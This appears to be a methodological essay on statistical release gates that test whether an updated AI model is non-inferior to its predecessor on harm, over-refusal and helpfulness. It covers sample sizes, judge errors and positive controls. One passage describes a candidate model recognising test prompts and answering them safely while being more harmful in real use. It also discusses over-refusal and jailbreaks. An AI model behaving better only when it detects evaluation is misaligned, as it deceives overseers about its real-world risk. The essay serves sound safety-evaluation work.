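The three tests have the same p-value, but the possible worsening is about 40 times as large in the smallest test as in the largest. *SafeStart* uses McNemar's test to look for differences and, separately, Tango's interval to establish non-inferiority.

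McNemar's test is useful for finding faults. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to check whether the compressed model is the wrong one in more than half of the disagreements. With about 20,000 test questions, it detected a drop in accuracy of only 0.3 points in one version of Llama 3.3 70B. They also recommend removing questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and add nothing to the test. That advice would be harmful in a non-inferiority gate. If a developer dropped all 3,928 prompts on which the two models agreed, the 0.3-point difference would become 12 out of 72, or 16.7 points, and the 1-point margin would be meaningless.

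A developer could instead skip those prompts but still count them in n as agreements, though this would miss some harm. When Kübler and colleagues cut a large set of exam questions almost in half, they lost about one in seven of the disagreements between a model and its compressed version (2,116 of 2,472 remained).

### How many prompts the test needs

The required number of prompts follows from the standard error. For a candidate exactly as safe as the reference, with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of passing, the approximate formulas are:

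- Separate prompts: n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²
- Same prompts: n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × d / margin²

Here p is the harm rate and d is the share of pairs that are discordant. The 1.96 sets the error rate and the 1.28 sets the chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power. At a harm rate of 2%, the results are:

| Design | Prompts per model, 1-point margin | Prompts per model, 0.5-point margin |
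|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 4,120 | 16,480 |
| Same prompts, 2% discordant | 2,100 | 8,410 |
| Same prompts, 1% discordant | 1,050 | 4,200 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Testing both models on the same prompts halves that number when their verdicts differ on 2% of prompts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the verdicts.

These figures assume no true difference. If the candidate is 0.3 points worse, only 0.7 points of the margin remain, and the developer needs about 4,290 pairs instead of 2,100. If the candidate is 0.2 points safer, about 1,460 are enough. A developer who expects a small worsening should plan for more pairs, because a test sized for equal safety will often fail such a candidate even when the worsening is tolerable.

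Many existing evaluations are far smaller than this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how further training changes models' behaviour. One of its tests uses 35 harmful requests, and the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time is 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. That is too few requests to test non-inferiority with a 1-point margin.

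*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates how many test items are needed to detect a given gap with 80% power. Entering the margin as the gap gives roughly the right number for a non-inferiority test, provided that the models are equally safe. The library's simpler formula doesn't account for models that tend to fail on the same items, but the library can also simulate them.

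The developer must estimate the share of discordant pairs beforehand, for example from a pilot run. Some pairs will disagree by chance. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its scores changed. Changing hardware or software in ways that should have made no difference raised this to as much as 2.8%. That model answered about 42% of questions correctly, which leaves far more room for scores to change by chance than a harm rate of 2% does.

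Comparing the reference model with itself measures this noise and checks the whole procedure. In Kaplan's version of this check, 40 model configurations each answered three sets of questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs wrongly excluded zero in 3 of the 120 comparisons, when about 6 would be expected by chance. Many more than 6 would have meant the intervals were too narrow to trust.

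### Repeated answers to the same prompt

A model can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time, so a developer can collect several answers per prompt from each model, calculate each model's share of harmful answers, and use the difference between the two shares as that prompt's result. The standard error is then calculated from the n differences, one per prompt. Counting every answer as an independent observation would make the interval too narrow.

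Miller divides the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from chance in the answers. With K answers per question:

Variance = [variance between questions + (variance between answers to one question) / K] / n

In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. No number of repeats could reduce it by more than two thirds. Adding questions reduces both the variance from the choice of questions and the variance from randomness in the answers, so new questions are a better use of money than repeats if they cost the same, though repeats make sense when good questions are scarce.

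Some evaluators avoid this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Miller advises against this unless zero is the setting under study. A prompt that gives users a harmful answer one time in ten at the normal setting could appear safe at zero.

A single run can miss many of the changes between two models. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) put 2,000 exam questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each, then compared the results with a single run at temperature zero. The chance of a correct answer had reliably changed on 425 questions, but the single run showed no change on 179 of them. It also marked 329 questions as changed, and 83 of those had not reliably changed. These errors can cancel out in an overall rate, so they matter most when a developer wants to know which prompts have become more dangerous.

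### Related prompts

Safety suites often contain many versions of the same request, such as paraphrases and translations. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating each family of related prompts as a unit. For each family, the developer subtracts the overall average from each paired difference, adds up the results, and squares the total. The developer then adds the squares from all the families, takes the square root, and divides by the number of prompts to get the standard error.

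The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, which would take nine times as many questions to offset. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings, and the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, the test that needed 2,100 unrelated prompts would need 6,300, or 1,050 questions in six wordings each.

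Automatic generation makes this mistake easy to make on a large scale. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful requests into a test set of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. The larger set covers languages much better, but a developer who entered 216,486 as the sample size would get far too narrow an interval. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the effective sample size may be closer to 200.

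### Stopping when the result is clear

Running and judging thousands of answers is expensive, so a developer may want to stop testing as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary 95% interval, checking after every batch and stopping at the first pass would give an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck. A sequential test allows repeated checks and still keeps the overall error rate below a fixed limit.

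*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents such a test. It works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Both models answer each new prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on the earlier answers, bets on how the two models' scores will differ. The test reports a change if the stake reaches 20. If the models behave identically, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

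The audit can also ignore changes within a tolerance ε by dividing the gambler's return on each prompt by exp(ε), so that betting on such changes is no longer profitable.

Richter and colleagues tested the strict version, with no tolerance, on three open-weight models whose safety training they had removed in stages. For Llama 3 8B, the audit detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of 2,000-prompt runs. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

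This audit suits a regulator who wants to know whether a deployed model has changed since its approval. Like a regression check, its null hypothesis is that any change is within the tolerance, which is the reverse of what a release gate needs. It also detects change in either direction, so it could flag a model that had become much less toxic.

For a gate, the gambler has to bet that the candidate is within the margin. One way is to multiply the stake after each prompt by 1 + λ(m − x), where m is the margin and x is +1 if only the candidate is harmful, −1 if only the reference is harmful, and 0 if they agree. The gambler must fix the size of the bet, λ, before each prompt. If the candidate's true worsening is at least m, the stake's expected value does not grow, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5%.

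With a 1-point margin and λ set to 0.4, each prompt where the models agree multiplies the stake by 1.004. A prompt where only the candidate is harmful multiplies it by 0.604, and one where only the reference is harmful multiplies it by 1.404. If the models are equally safe and disagree on 2% of prompts, the stake reaches 40 after about 1,650 prompts on average, compared with 2,100 in the fixed-size test. An unlucky run can take much longer, so the developer should also set a maximum number of prompts and fail any candidate that has not passed by then.

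### Several harms

Most developers will want to test more than one harm. Suppose a suite covers ten, each with its own prompts and margin, and the candidate must be non-inferior on all of them.

Testing for several harms doesn't require making each test stricter. Researchers usually do this because more tests mean more chances of a false finding, but here the candidate must pass every test. If it exceeds the margin on even one harm, it can get through only by passing that harm's test by luck, which has at most a 2.5% chance. Having to pass nine other tests can only reduce that chance. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives a formal proof. The guarantee applies to a single release decision, not to the error rate over many releases.

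Correcting anyway, by dividing the 2.5% by ten, would raise the number of prompts needed per harm by about 43% if the developer wanted each test to have 99% power.

The real difficulty is that a safe candidate has ten chances to fail. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, an equally safe candidate passes all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. To get back to 90% overall, the developer can divide the acceptable 10% chance of failure among the tests, which gives each a 1% chance of failure and therefore 99% power:

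| Harms tested | Chance of passing all at 90% power each | Power each test needs for 90% overall | Pairs needed per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 59% | 98% | 3,220 |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 3,670 |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 4,110 |

The last column uses a 1-point margin and 2% discordant pairs for every harm. With ten harms, the suite needs about 36,700 prompts. If the results for different harms are correlated, the chance of passing them all is higher than in the second column. Dividing the chance of failure among the harms works whether or not the results are correlated.

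If requiring non-inferiority on every harm is too expensive, it is better to test fewer harms, chosen in advance for their importance, than to let the candidate fail on one. Passing a candidate that is non-inferior on nine harms out of ten would remove the guarantee, because a candidate that gave far more help with weapons but was no worse on the other nine would usually pass.

### How a pooled harm rate hides a trade

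The cheapest alternative is to combine all the prompts into one harm rate and test that. But a pooled rate lets an improvement in one harm pay for a worsening in another:

| Harm | Prompts | Harmful outputs, reference | Harmful outputs, candidate | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3,600 | 76 (2.1%) | 48 (1.3%) | −0.8 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 400 | 4 (1.0%) | 32 (8.0%) | +7.0 |
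| Pooled | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 80 (2.0%) | 0.0 |

If the models disagree on 84 of these prompts, the upper end of the pooled interval is about 0.45 points, so the candidate passes a 1-point margin even though it helps with cyberattacks eight times as often as the reference model. How far the insult rate must fall to offset a given rise in the cyberattack rate depends only on how many prompts of each kind are in the suite. Weighting each harm by its severity would make this trade-off deliberate, but a large enough fall in insults could still offset more help with cyberattacks.

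Such changes do occur. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them after harmful training, while the overall score did not change. In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but did worse in physics.

Kübler and colleagues supplement their pooled test with one based on the task that shows the strongest evidence of decline. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test found no significant decline (p = 0.21), while the single-task test gave a p-value of 0.014. This could be a false alarm, since they run several tests on many models, but it shows how a large pool of unaffected questions can dilute the evidence of a problem in one area.

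Separate tests prevent trades only between the categories the developer has defined. Within a category called "dangerous information", a model could still get worse on explosives, improve on drugs, and pass. Since each new category needs thousands of prompts, it makes sense to separate only the harms that the developer would refuse to trade against each other.

### Guardrail metrics and the test for helpfulness

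Once the candidate has passed every harm test, the developer runs a superiority test on helpfulness. A proven gain justifies accepting any extra harm within the margins.

Technology companies already use a rule of this form for ordinary product changes. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the changed product and others the current one, then compares the outcomes. Schultzberg and colleagues describe the rule behind Spotify's recommendations on whether to release a change. Success metrics are outcomes the change should improve, such as minutes of music played. Guardrail metrics are outcomes that must not get much worse, such as minutes of podcasts played. The core of the rule is to release the change only if:

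- at least one success metric is significantly better, and
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.

In an AI release gate, the harms would be the guardrails and helpfulness would be the success metric. Each guardrail test can use the full 2.5% error rate. A developer who accepts a gain on any one of five helpfulness measures has five chances of finding one by luck, so each helpfulness test should use 0.5%. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids this correction.

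Adding the helpfulness test also raises the power each test needs. With G guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable overall chance of failure by G + 1 to set the limit for each test. For ten harms and one helpfulness measure, 90% power overall requires about 99.1% for each test. If the candidate's true advantage is 2 points on a set of tasks and the models disagree on 10% of them, the helpfulness test needs about 4,650 tasks, compared with 2,600 at 90% power.

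Because the candidate has to pass every test, running the helpfulness test first would not change the error rates. The order still matters because decision-makers who already know that a candidate is much more helpful have a motive to explain away a failed harm test.

Spotify's full rule is stricter than the core rule. It also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse than before, even by an amount within the margin, or if checks on the experiment itself fail. In the first section's example with 20,000 prompts per model, the candidate was non-inferior but also significantly worse, so it would pass the simple gate but could fail a rule like Spotify's.

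This extra condition catches small, real declines. But in a large enough test, almost any worsening is statistically significant, so the margin gradually stops mattering as the test grows. For a model release, a significant worsening within the margin makes more sense as a reason for review than as an automatic failure.

### Refusing more

A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, so it would pass any harm test. Real candidates can benefit from the same weakness to a lesser degree by refusing more requests that merely look dangerous, which is called over-refusal. To measure it, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous terms in harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the rest of the wording. A good model should refuse the original request and answer the altered one.

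Their results for Apertus, a family of open models, include two possible successors to the same 8-billion-parameter model. One is the next official version. The other is the older model after further training on the researchers' own safety data:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score (MMLU) | Mathematics score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (reference) | 10.3% | 10.3% | 61.6 | 63.3 |
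| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 23.2% | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| Apertus 8B, further safety training | 1.4% | 6.3% | 61.7 | 51.4 |

On these figures, Apertus v1.5 does far better than the reference on harm and on both tests of ability. It would probably pass a gate with only harm and helpfulness tests, although it refuses more than twice as many harmless requests as the reference. The helpfulness tests don't detect this because exam questions and mathematics problems rarely look dangerous. Over-refusal therefore needs its own non-inferiority test, on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

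The model with further safety training produces less harm and fewer refusals, which shows that reducing harm does not have to increase refusals. But its mathematics score falls by 12 points, so it would fail a helpfulness test based on mathematics.

More refusals also give only limited protection against determined users. When the researchers added jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals) to the requests, Apertus v1.5 still answered 24.6% of the harmful ones, while the older model answered 31.8%.

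The over-refusal test works like the harm tests, except that a pair is discordant when only one model refuses a harmless prompt. Ten harms, over-refusal and helpfulness make twelve tests, and each needs about 99.2% power to give 90% power overall. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the margin is 3 points, the over-refusal test needs about 2,100 harmless prompts.

Those prompts have to be harmless. Human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts. When they disagreed, it was often because the altered request still seemed harmful. The refusal rates in the table may therefore overstate the problem, and some of the extra refusals by Apertus v1.5 may have been correct. A developer should have people check the prompts before the test, since a candidate could otherwise fail for refusing requests that are actually harmful.

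Developers also need to check separately for answers that break down, because an empty or garbled answer is rarely harmful. In Kaplan's experiments, one reasoning model almost never ran out of its text allowance at first, but after training on correct medical advice it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. *SafeStart* checks for repetition instead, and flags an answer as degenerate if more than half of its three-word sequences are repeats. A developer should count such failures on harmless prompts together with refusals, since neither helps the user.

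The margin for over-refusal can be much wider than the margins for severe harms. A wrongly refused user can often rephrase the request or look elsewhere, whereas some harmful answers do irreversible damage. A strict limit on over-refusal could also block a candidate that greatly reduces a severe harm.

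## When the evaluation cannot detect a worse model

A test with too few prompts usually blocks a candidate, but some faults in an evaluation make a candidate more likely to pass. If the evaluation makes two models look more alike than they are, the measured difference moves towards zero, which is inside any margin. Adding prompts doesn't fix this, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

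### Assay sensitivity and constancy in drug trials

Schumi and Wittes conclude that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They describe a trial that was meant to give one group the new drug and the other the old one, but the randomisation was botched and half of each group got each drug. Such a trial would probably find no difference between the groups, so it would fail as a superiority trial but pass as a non-inferiority trial, however bad the new drug was.

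The botched trial lacks assay sensitivity, which is the ability to show a difference when one exists. A superiority trial that succeeds has shown this ability by finding a difference, but a non-inferiority trial can succeed without it. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* points out that a successful non-inferiority result can mean either that both drugs work or that neither does.

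The best check is a third group of patients on placebo. If the old drug beats placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the new trial can evidently detect a difference of that size. Few of the trials in that review had a placebo group.

Without a placebo group, investigators must assume that the old drug works about as well now as in the trials that established its effect (the constancy assumption). *Assessing noninferiority* (2019) notes that the clinical data needed to check this are typically lacking. EMA asks sponsors to compare the new trial with the old ones in detail, including who the patients were, how results on the old drug compared and varied, how often patients departed from the protocol and how much data is missing. If the old drug performs differently from what the sponsor assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the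 start, EMA recommends against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group, and a superiority trial may then be the only option.

### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

If neither model gives a harmful answer to any of 4,000 prompts, the upper end of Tango's interval is about 0.1 percentage points, so the candidate passes almost any margin. Two very safe models would produce this result, but so would two dangerous models if the prompts were all crude requests that both had learned to refuse.

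*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four language models on 538 plain queries in Chinese, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.93% to 3.35%. On 8,877 adversarial queries, the range was 11.68% to 30.05%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates grew from 2.4 to 18.4 percentage points, so two models could be within a point or two of each other on plain queries and far apart on adversarial ones.

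Weak attacks have the same effect as easy prompts. A jailbreak that fails against both models provides no evidence about what a more persistent attacker could do to either. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists testing with a fraction of the computing power used in real deployment as one of the field's shortcomings. A more capable candidate may gain more from extra computing power than the reference does, in which case such a test would understate the difference between them.

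Attacks can also be too strong. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, a language model called the auditor plays the user and probes the tested model over several turns. With GPT-5 as the auditor, all the safety-trained models scored so low that the differences between them collapsed. A strong auditor is useful for finding failures, but if every model fails, including the reference, a non-inferiority test will pass them all. A developer can avoid both extremes by including attacks of several strengths and checking that the reference model fails on some prompts and succeeds on others.

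### Leaked prompts and recognised tests

If test prompts leak into the training data, a model can learn safe answers to those prompts without becoming safer in general. The candidate is usually the newer model, so it has had more opportunity to learn them. Suppose half of a test suite has leaked, and the candidate gives harmful answers to none of the leaked prompts and to 4% of the others. Its measured harm rate is 2%. A reference model that has seen none of the prompts and gives harmful answers to 2% of them would get the same score, even though the candidate is twice as harmful on new requests.

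Developers can also overfit to a suite without training on it, by adjusting the candidate until it scores well. To address this, Sunaryono separates the data used to choose an update from the data used to judge it. For a safety gate, that means keeping the final test prompts away from the team that builds the model.

The most direct remedy is to use new prompts for each release. Scores on them can't be compared with old scores, but the gate still works if the developer runs both models on the new prompts. Publishing the prompts makes it easier for outsiders to check the result, and *When No Benchmark Exists* released its prompts partly for this reason. But published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, so a developer could publish each set after the release decision and then stop using it.

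New prompts don't help much if a model can tell that they are a test, because it may then behave better than it would with real users. *When No Benchmark Exists* cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated". The tool in *When No Benchmark Exists* has no protection against models recognising a test, and its developers leave open whether this matters for the fairly small models they tested.

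A candidate that behaves more safely when it recognises a test prompt could easily produce a false pass. For example, a reference model might treat test prompts like any others and have a harm rate of 2% both in tests and in use. The candidate might have a rate of 5% in use, but recognise 80% of the test prompts and answer all of those safely. Its measured rate would be 1%, so it would appear to be the safer model.

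Making tests resemble real use should reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating a model's deployment before release, because most current evaluations give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave. A developer could also give both models an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of each request. If the candidate is much safer on the artificial versions and the reference isn't, the candidate is probably recognising tests. Finding no such gap is only weak evidence that it isn't, since it may recognise both versions as tests.

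### What a noisy judge does to the difference

Most large evaluations use another language model as an automated judge of which answers are harmful. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. For a true harm rate p:

Measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

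Measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, the factor is 0.68. If the reference model's true harm rate is 2.0% and the candidate's is 3.4%, the expected measured rates are 3.36% and 4.31%. The true difference of 1.4 points shrinks to a measured difference of 0.95, which is inside a 1-point margin. With this judge, a 1-point margin on the measured rates corresponds to a margin of 1.47 points on the true rates.

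The upper end of the candidate's interval must still fall below the margin, so the candidate will usually fail a test of ordinary size. If both models give harmful answers to the same 1.2% of prompts and the judge's errors are independent, the candidate has about a 3% chance of passing with 4,000 prompts, compared with about 0.03% with a perfect judge. The bigger problem is that adding prompts makes a false pass more likely with this judge, whereas it would make one less likely with a perfect judge. At 2 million prompts, the chance of a false pass with this judge is about three in four.

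Medical researchers have found the same shrinkage when a program reads patients' records to decide who had a particular outcome. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial with 2,512 patients that could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points if the program made no mistakes. If the program's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the smallest detectable difference would nearly double but stay under 10 points.

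A ratio margin is even more vulnerable to false positives. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a vaccine with an infection risk 25% higher than that of the standard vaccine. Their margin was a ratio of 1.25, so the new vaccine should have passed only 2.5% of the time. When the true risk was 2% and the blood test for infection had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, it passed in 51.6% of trials. With a specificity of 95%, it passed in 96.8%. Missed infections alone had almost no effect, because they reduced both groups' measured rates by the same proportion. False positives added a similar number of apparent infections to each group, which pulled the ratio towards 1.

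For the two models above, the true ratio is 1.7 but the measured ratio is 1.28. The gap is wider when harm is rare. If the reference model's true rate is 0.2% and the candidate's is 1%, the candidate is five times as harmful, but the measured ratio is about 1.25.

### How good the judges are

A sensitivity of 0.70 is realistic for some judges. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents make unauthorized payments. The record of each agent's actions shows whether the money moved, so the researchers could check two language-model judges against it. Grok 4.6 identified 99.1% of the confirmed bad transfers and Mistral Medium 3.5 only 64.4%. The researchers based their main results on that record instead of the judges. Developers should do the same for any harm that leaves such a record, but no comparable record exists for dangerous advice.

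On some tasks, the best model judges are about as reliable as people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which covers requests to break the norms of honest research, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Pairs of humans agreed with each other on 90.5% to 93.2%. Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both among humans and between humans and the judges.

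Overall agreement can mislead when harm is rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer harmless is right 98% of the time, yet it would pass every candidate. Developers therefore need to know the judge's sensitivity, which they can estimate only from answers that people have found harmful.

### SURE

The choice of judge can matter far more than the choice of statistical test. *SURE*, a paper by Han, Jung and Lee presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a protocol for reviewing model updates. The protocol uses a frozen safety suite, a judge policy declared in advance and an exact test of paired verdicts on the old and new models, and it leads to one of three decisions: release, block or escalate. The published abstract does not specify a null hypothesis or a non-inferiority margin, so rejecting an update could mean that the judge's verdicts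 showed a worsening, or only that they did not rule one out.

Han and colleagues applied the gate to 10 pairs of models under 12 policies, each relying on a single judge, and it rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. The choice of paired test hardly mattered, since the alternatives agreed with the default in 95 of 96 comparisons, but the choice of judge mattered a great deal. For one pair of models, the gate would have rejected the update with none of the 12 judges, and for another it would have done so with 11 of them. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between the pairs, but the choice of judge can determine the outcome when the gate rejects an update with some judges and allows it with others.

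Five people then labelled 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The audit found judge policies that were stable but uninformative, so a judge can give consistent verdicts and still be useless for the decision.

### Which errors cancel between two models

Comparing two models under the same conditions removes some errors but not others. The table uses the earlier true harm rates of 2.0% and 3.4%, and assumes that a model always answers safely when it recognises a test:

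| Error in the evaluation | Reference, measured | Candidate, measured | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 3.40% | +1.40 | 1.70 |
| Judge flags 2% of harmless answers | 3.96% | 5.33% | +1.37 | 1.35 |
| Judge misses 30% of harmful answers | 1.40% | 2.38% | +0.98 | 1.70 |
| Judge makes both errors | 3.36% | 4.31% | +0.95 | 1.28 |
| Both errors, but the judge flags only 1% of the candidate's harmless answers | 3.36% | 3.35% | −0.01 | 1.00 |
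| Both models recognise half of the prompts | 1.00% | 1.70% | +0.70 | 1.70 |
| Only the candidate recognises half of the prompts | 2.00% | 1.70% | −0.30 | 0.85 |

If false alarms affect both models equally, they lower the ratio but barely change the difference, while equal rates of missed harms lower the difference but not the ratio. With enough prompts, a developer who requires a difference below 1 point and a ratio below 1.5 would block this candidate if the judge made only one of these errors. If the judge makes both, the expected results are inside both limits.

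Errors that affect the two models unequally are the most dangerous, because they can hide the whole difference between the models or reverse it. When only the candidate recognises the test, it appears safer than the reference. A change of one percentage point in the judge's false alarm rate can hide a worsening of 1.4 points.

A safety judge's error rate may well differ between two models. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes, such as in the style of a model's output, can shift this rate by up to 0.24. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argue that the usual ways of validating judges don't account for this, even though models have distinct styles and attacks distort their answers further. A new model that writes longer or more polite answers than the old one could therefore score better or worse without any change in safety.

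*When No Benchmark Exists* is more optimistic about judges. In its experiments, reliable judges often disagreed by one step on a five-step severity scale but rarely about whether a failure was critical. The researchers expect most of this disagreement to cancel when they compare two models, but they didn't measure how much does. They found that the auditor's effect doesn't cancel in the same way, because changing the auditor changes the measured gap between the models.

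### Testing the evaluation with a worse model

A developer can check assay sensitivity by putting a positive control, a model known to be more harmful than the reference, through the same gate as the candidate. If the control passes, the evaluation can't detect an increase in harm of that size, and the candidate's pass isn't evidence of non-inferiority. A helpful-only model is a poor basis for the margin, but it can work well as a positive control, as the equivalent of a placebo group.

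*When No Benchmark Exists* uses this idea to validate an evaluation that has no human labels. Its tool, SimpleAudit, gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100, and the researchers required three things of it:

- **It must detect a known difference.** They compared safety-trained models with versions of the same models whose refusals had been disabled. With a strong judge and auditor, a randomly chosen run of the safe version scored higher than one of the altered version 98% to 100% of the time. With weaker but still reliable combinations, the figure was at least 89%.
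- **The scores must depend mainly on the model under test.** The model accounted for more of the variation in scores (0.52 on a measure called partial eta squared) than the auditor (0.28) or the judge (0.25).
- **The scores must be repeatable.** For safe models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average. The average of nine runs was within 0.9 points.

The judges also had to recognise severe failures. Of the cases GPT-5 rated critical or high-severity, the smallest local model rated 44% as low-severity or passes. The two largest local models did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged the cases again.

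This is good evidence that SimpleAudit responds to safety training, but much weaker evidence that it could support a strict gate. Disabling a model's refusals makes a very large difference, and an evaluation that detects it can still miss a worsening of 1 or 2 points. The researchers used only eight scenarios and acknowledge that their control doesn't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour.

A control for a release gate should be only slightly worse than the margin allows. Balachandran tests his procedure on 715 pairs of original and updated models and measures how well it detects deliberately introduced losses of 2 points or more. A safety team could build a similar control by mixing a helpful-only model's answers with the reference model's. If the helpful-only model has a harm rate of 40% and the reference model 2%, using the helpful-only model's answers on about 5% of prompts raises the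 overall rate by 2 points. With a 1-point margin and enough prompts, the gate should block this mixture almost every time.

To test the judge separately, the developer can replace some of the reference model's answers with answers that people have confirmed to be harmful. In a test with 4,000 prompts, replacing 80 answers raises the true harm rate by about 2 points. A judge with the error rates above would flag about 56 of the 80, and the measured rate would rise by only 1.3 points.

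Neither control deals with test recognition. A helpful-only model gives harmful answers whether or not it recognises a test, so the suite can catch it easily and still miss a candidate that behaves well only under evaluation. Developers would need a control trained to behave that way, and even then the candidate might recognise tests from different clues.

### Rerunning the reference model

The developer should run the reference model again alongside the candidate instead of using its old score. Otherwise, any change in the judge looks like a change in safety. If an update to the judge reduced its false alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the candidate would appear about 1 point safer than an equally safe reference model scored before the update.

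The developer should test both models with the same judge, prompts, sampling settings and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, finds that controlling a judge's temperature is not enough to make its safety verdicts reproducible. The developer should therefore have the judge grade both models' answers together, in random order, without telling it which model wrote which. To check for drift between batches, *Beyond the Document* (2026) mixed 60 earlier answers per test package into a later batch for blind regrading, and each judge repeated its earlier pass-or-fail verdict 97% to 100% of the time. A judge that consistently makes the same mistakes would also pass this check.

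Rerunning the reference model also tests the constancy assumption, which is that the model is still as safe as it was when the developer approved it. If its harm rate was 2% at approval and is now 6% because attackers have found better jailbreaks, the old approval no longer shows that it is acceptably safe. A candidate that also has a 6% harm rate could then pass the comparison, even though that rate is three times the one the developer approved.

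The developer has to be sure that the rerun uses the same reference model. Users interact with a whole system, which can include moderation filters and hidden instructions that change without notice. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from 13 providers and found that none let an outsider fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system in use. Developers can keep their own records, but an outside evaluator who reruns the reference through a public interface may be testing a different system from the one first evaluated.

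Identical conditions can also favour one model. A scaffold built for the reference might not give the candidate the tools or time to use its new abilities, including harmful ones. The developer could test both models in the old scaffold and in the one planned for release, and require the candidate to pass in both.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known and equal for both models, the developer can correct for them by dividing the measured difference and both ends of its interval by 0.68, or equivalently by reducing the margin from 1 point to 0.68. The corrected test needs many more prompts. An equally safe candidate needed about 2,100 prompts for a 90% chance of passing with a perfect judge, but it needs about 12,700 with this judge and the corrected margin, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

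Having people check every answer the judge flags takes less work. At the reference model's true rate of 2%, more than half of the flagged answers are false alarms, and removing them leaves missed harms as the only errors. The factor becomes 0.70, and the test needs about 3,900 prompts. People would read only about 260 answers.

The missed harms are harder to find because they are scattered among the answers the judge did not flag, and a random sample of 1,000 of those answers would contain only about six harmful ones. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.70 to within 5 points either way would take about 320 answers known to be harmful. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), compared its judge with people on 73 responses, of which only nine were positive cases. The 95% interval for agreement, measured by kappa, ran from 0.42 (moderate) to 1.00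 (perfect).

The developer can also estimate the judge's sensitivity from the confirmed harmful answers used to test it, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of harm and styles of writing in those answers. The answers should include some from each model, because the correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between models. When the estimate is uncertain, using the low end of its range makes the gate stricter. For example, if the judge might catch only 60% of harmful answers, a 1-point margin for actual harm should become a 0.6-point margin for the harm measured after people have removed the false alarms.

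## Biocreep, the decline that a chain of passed tests allows

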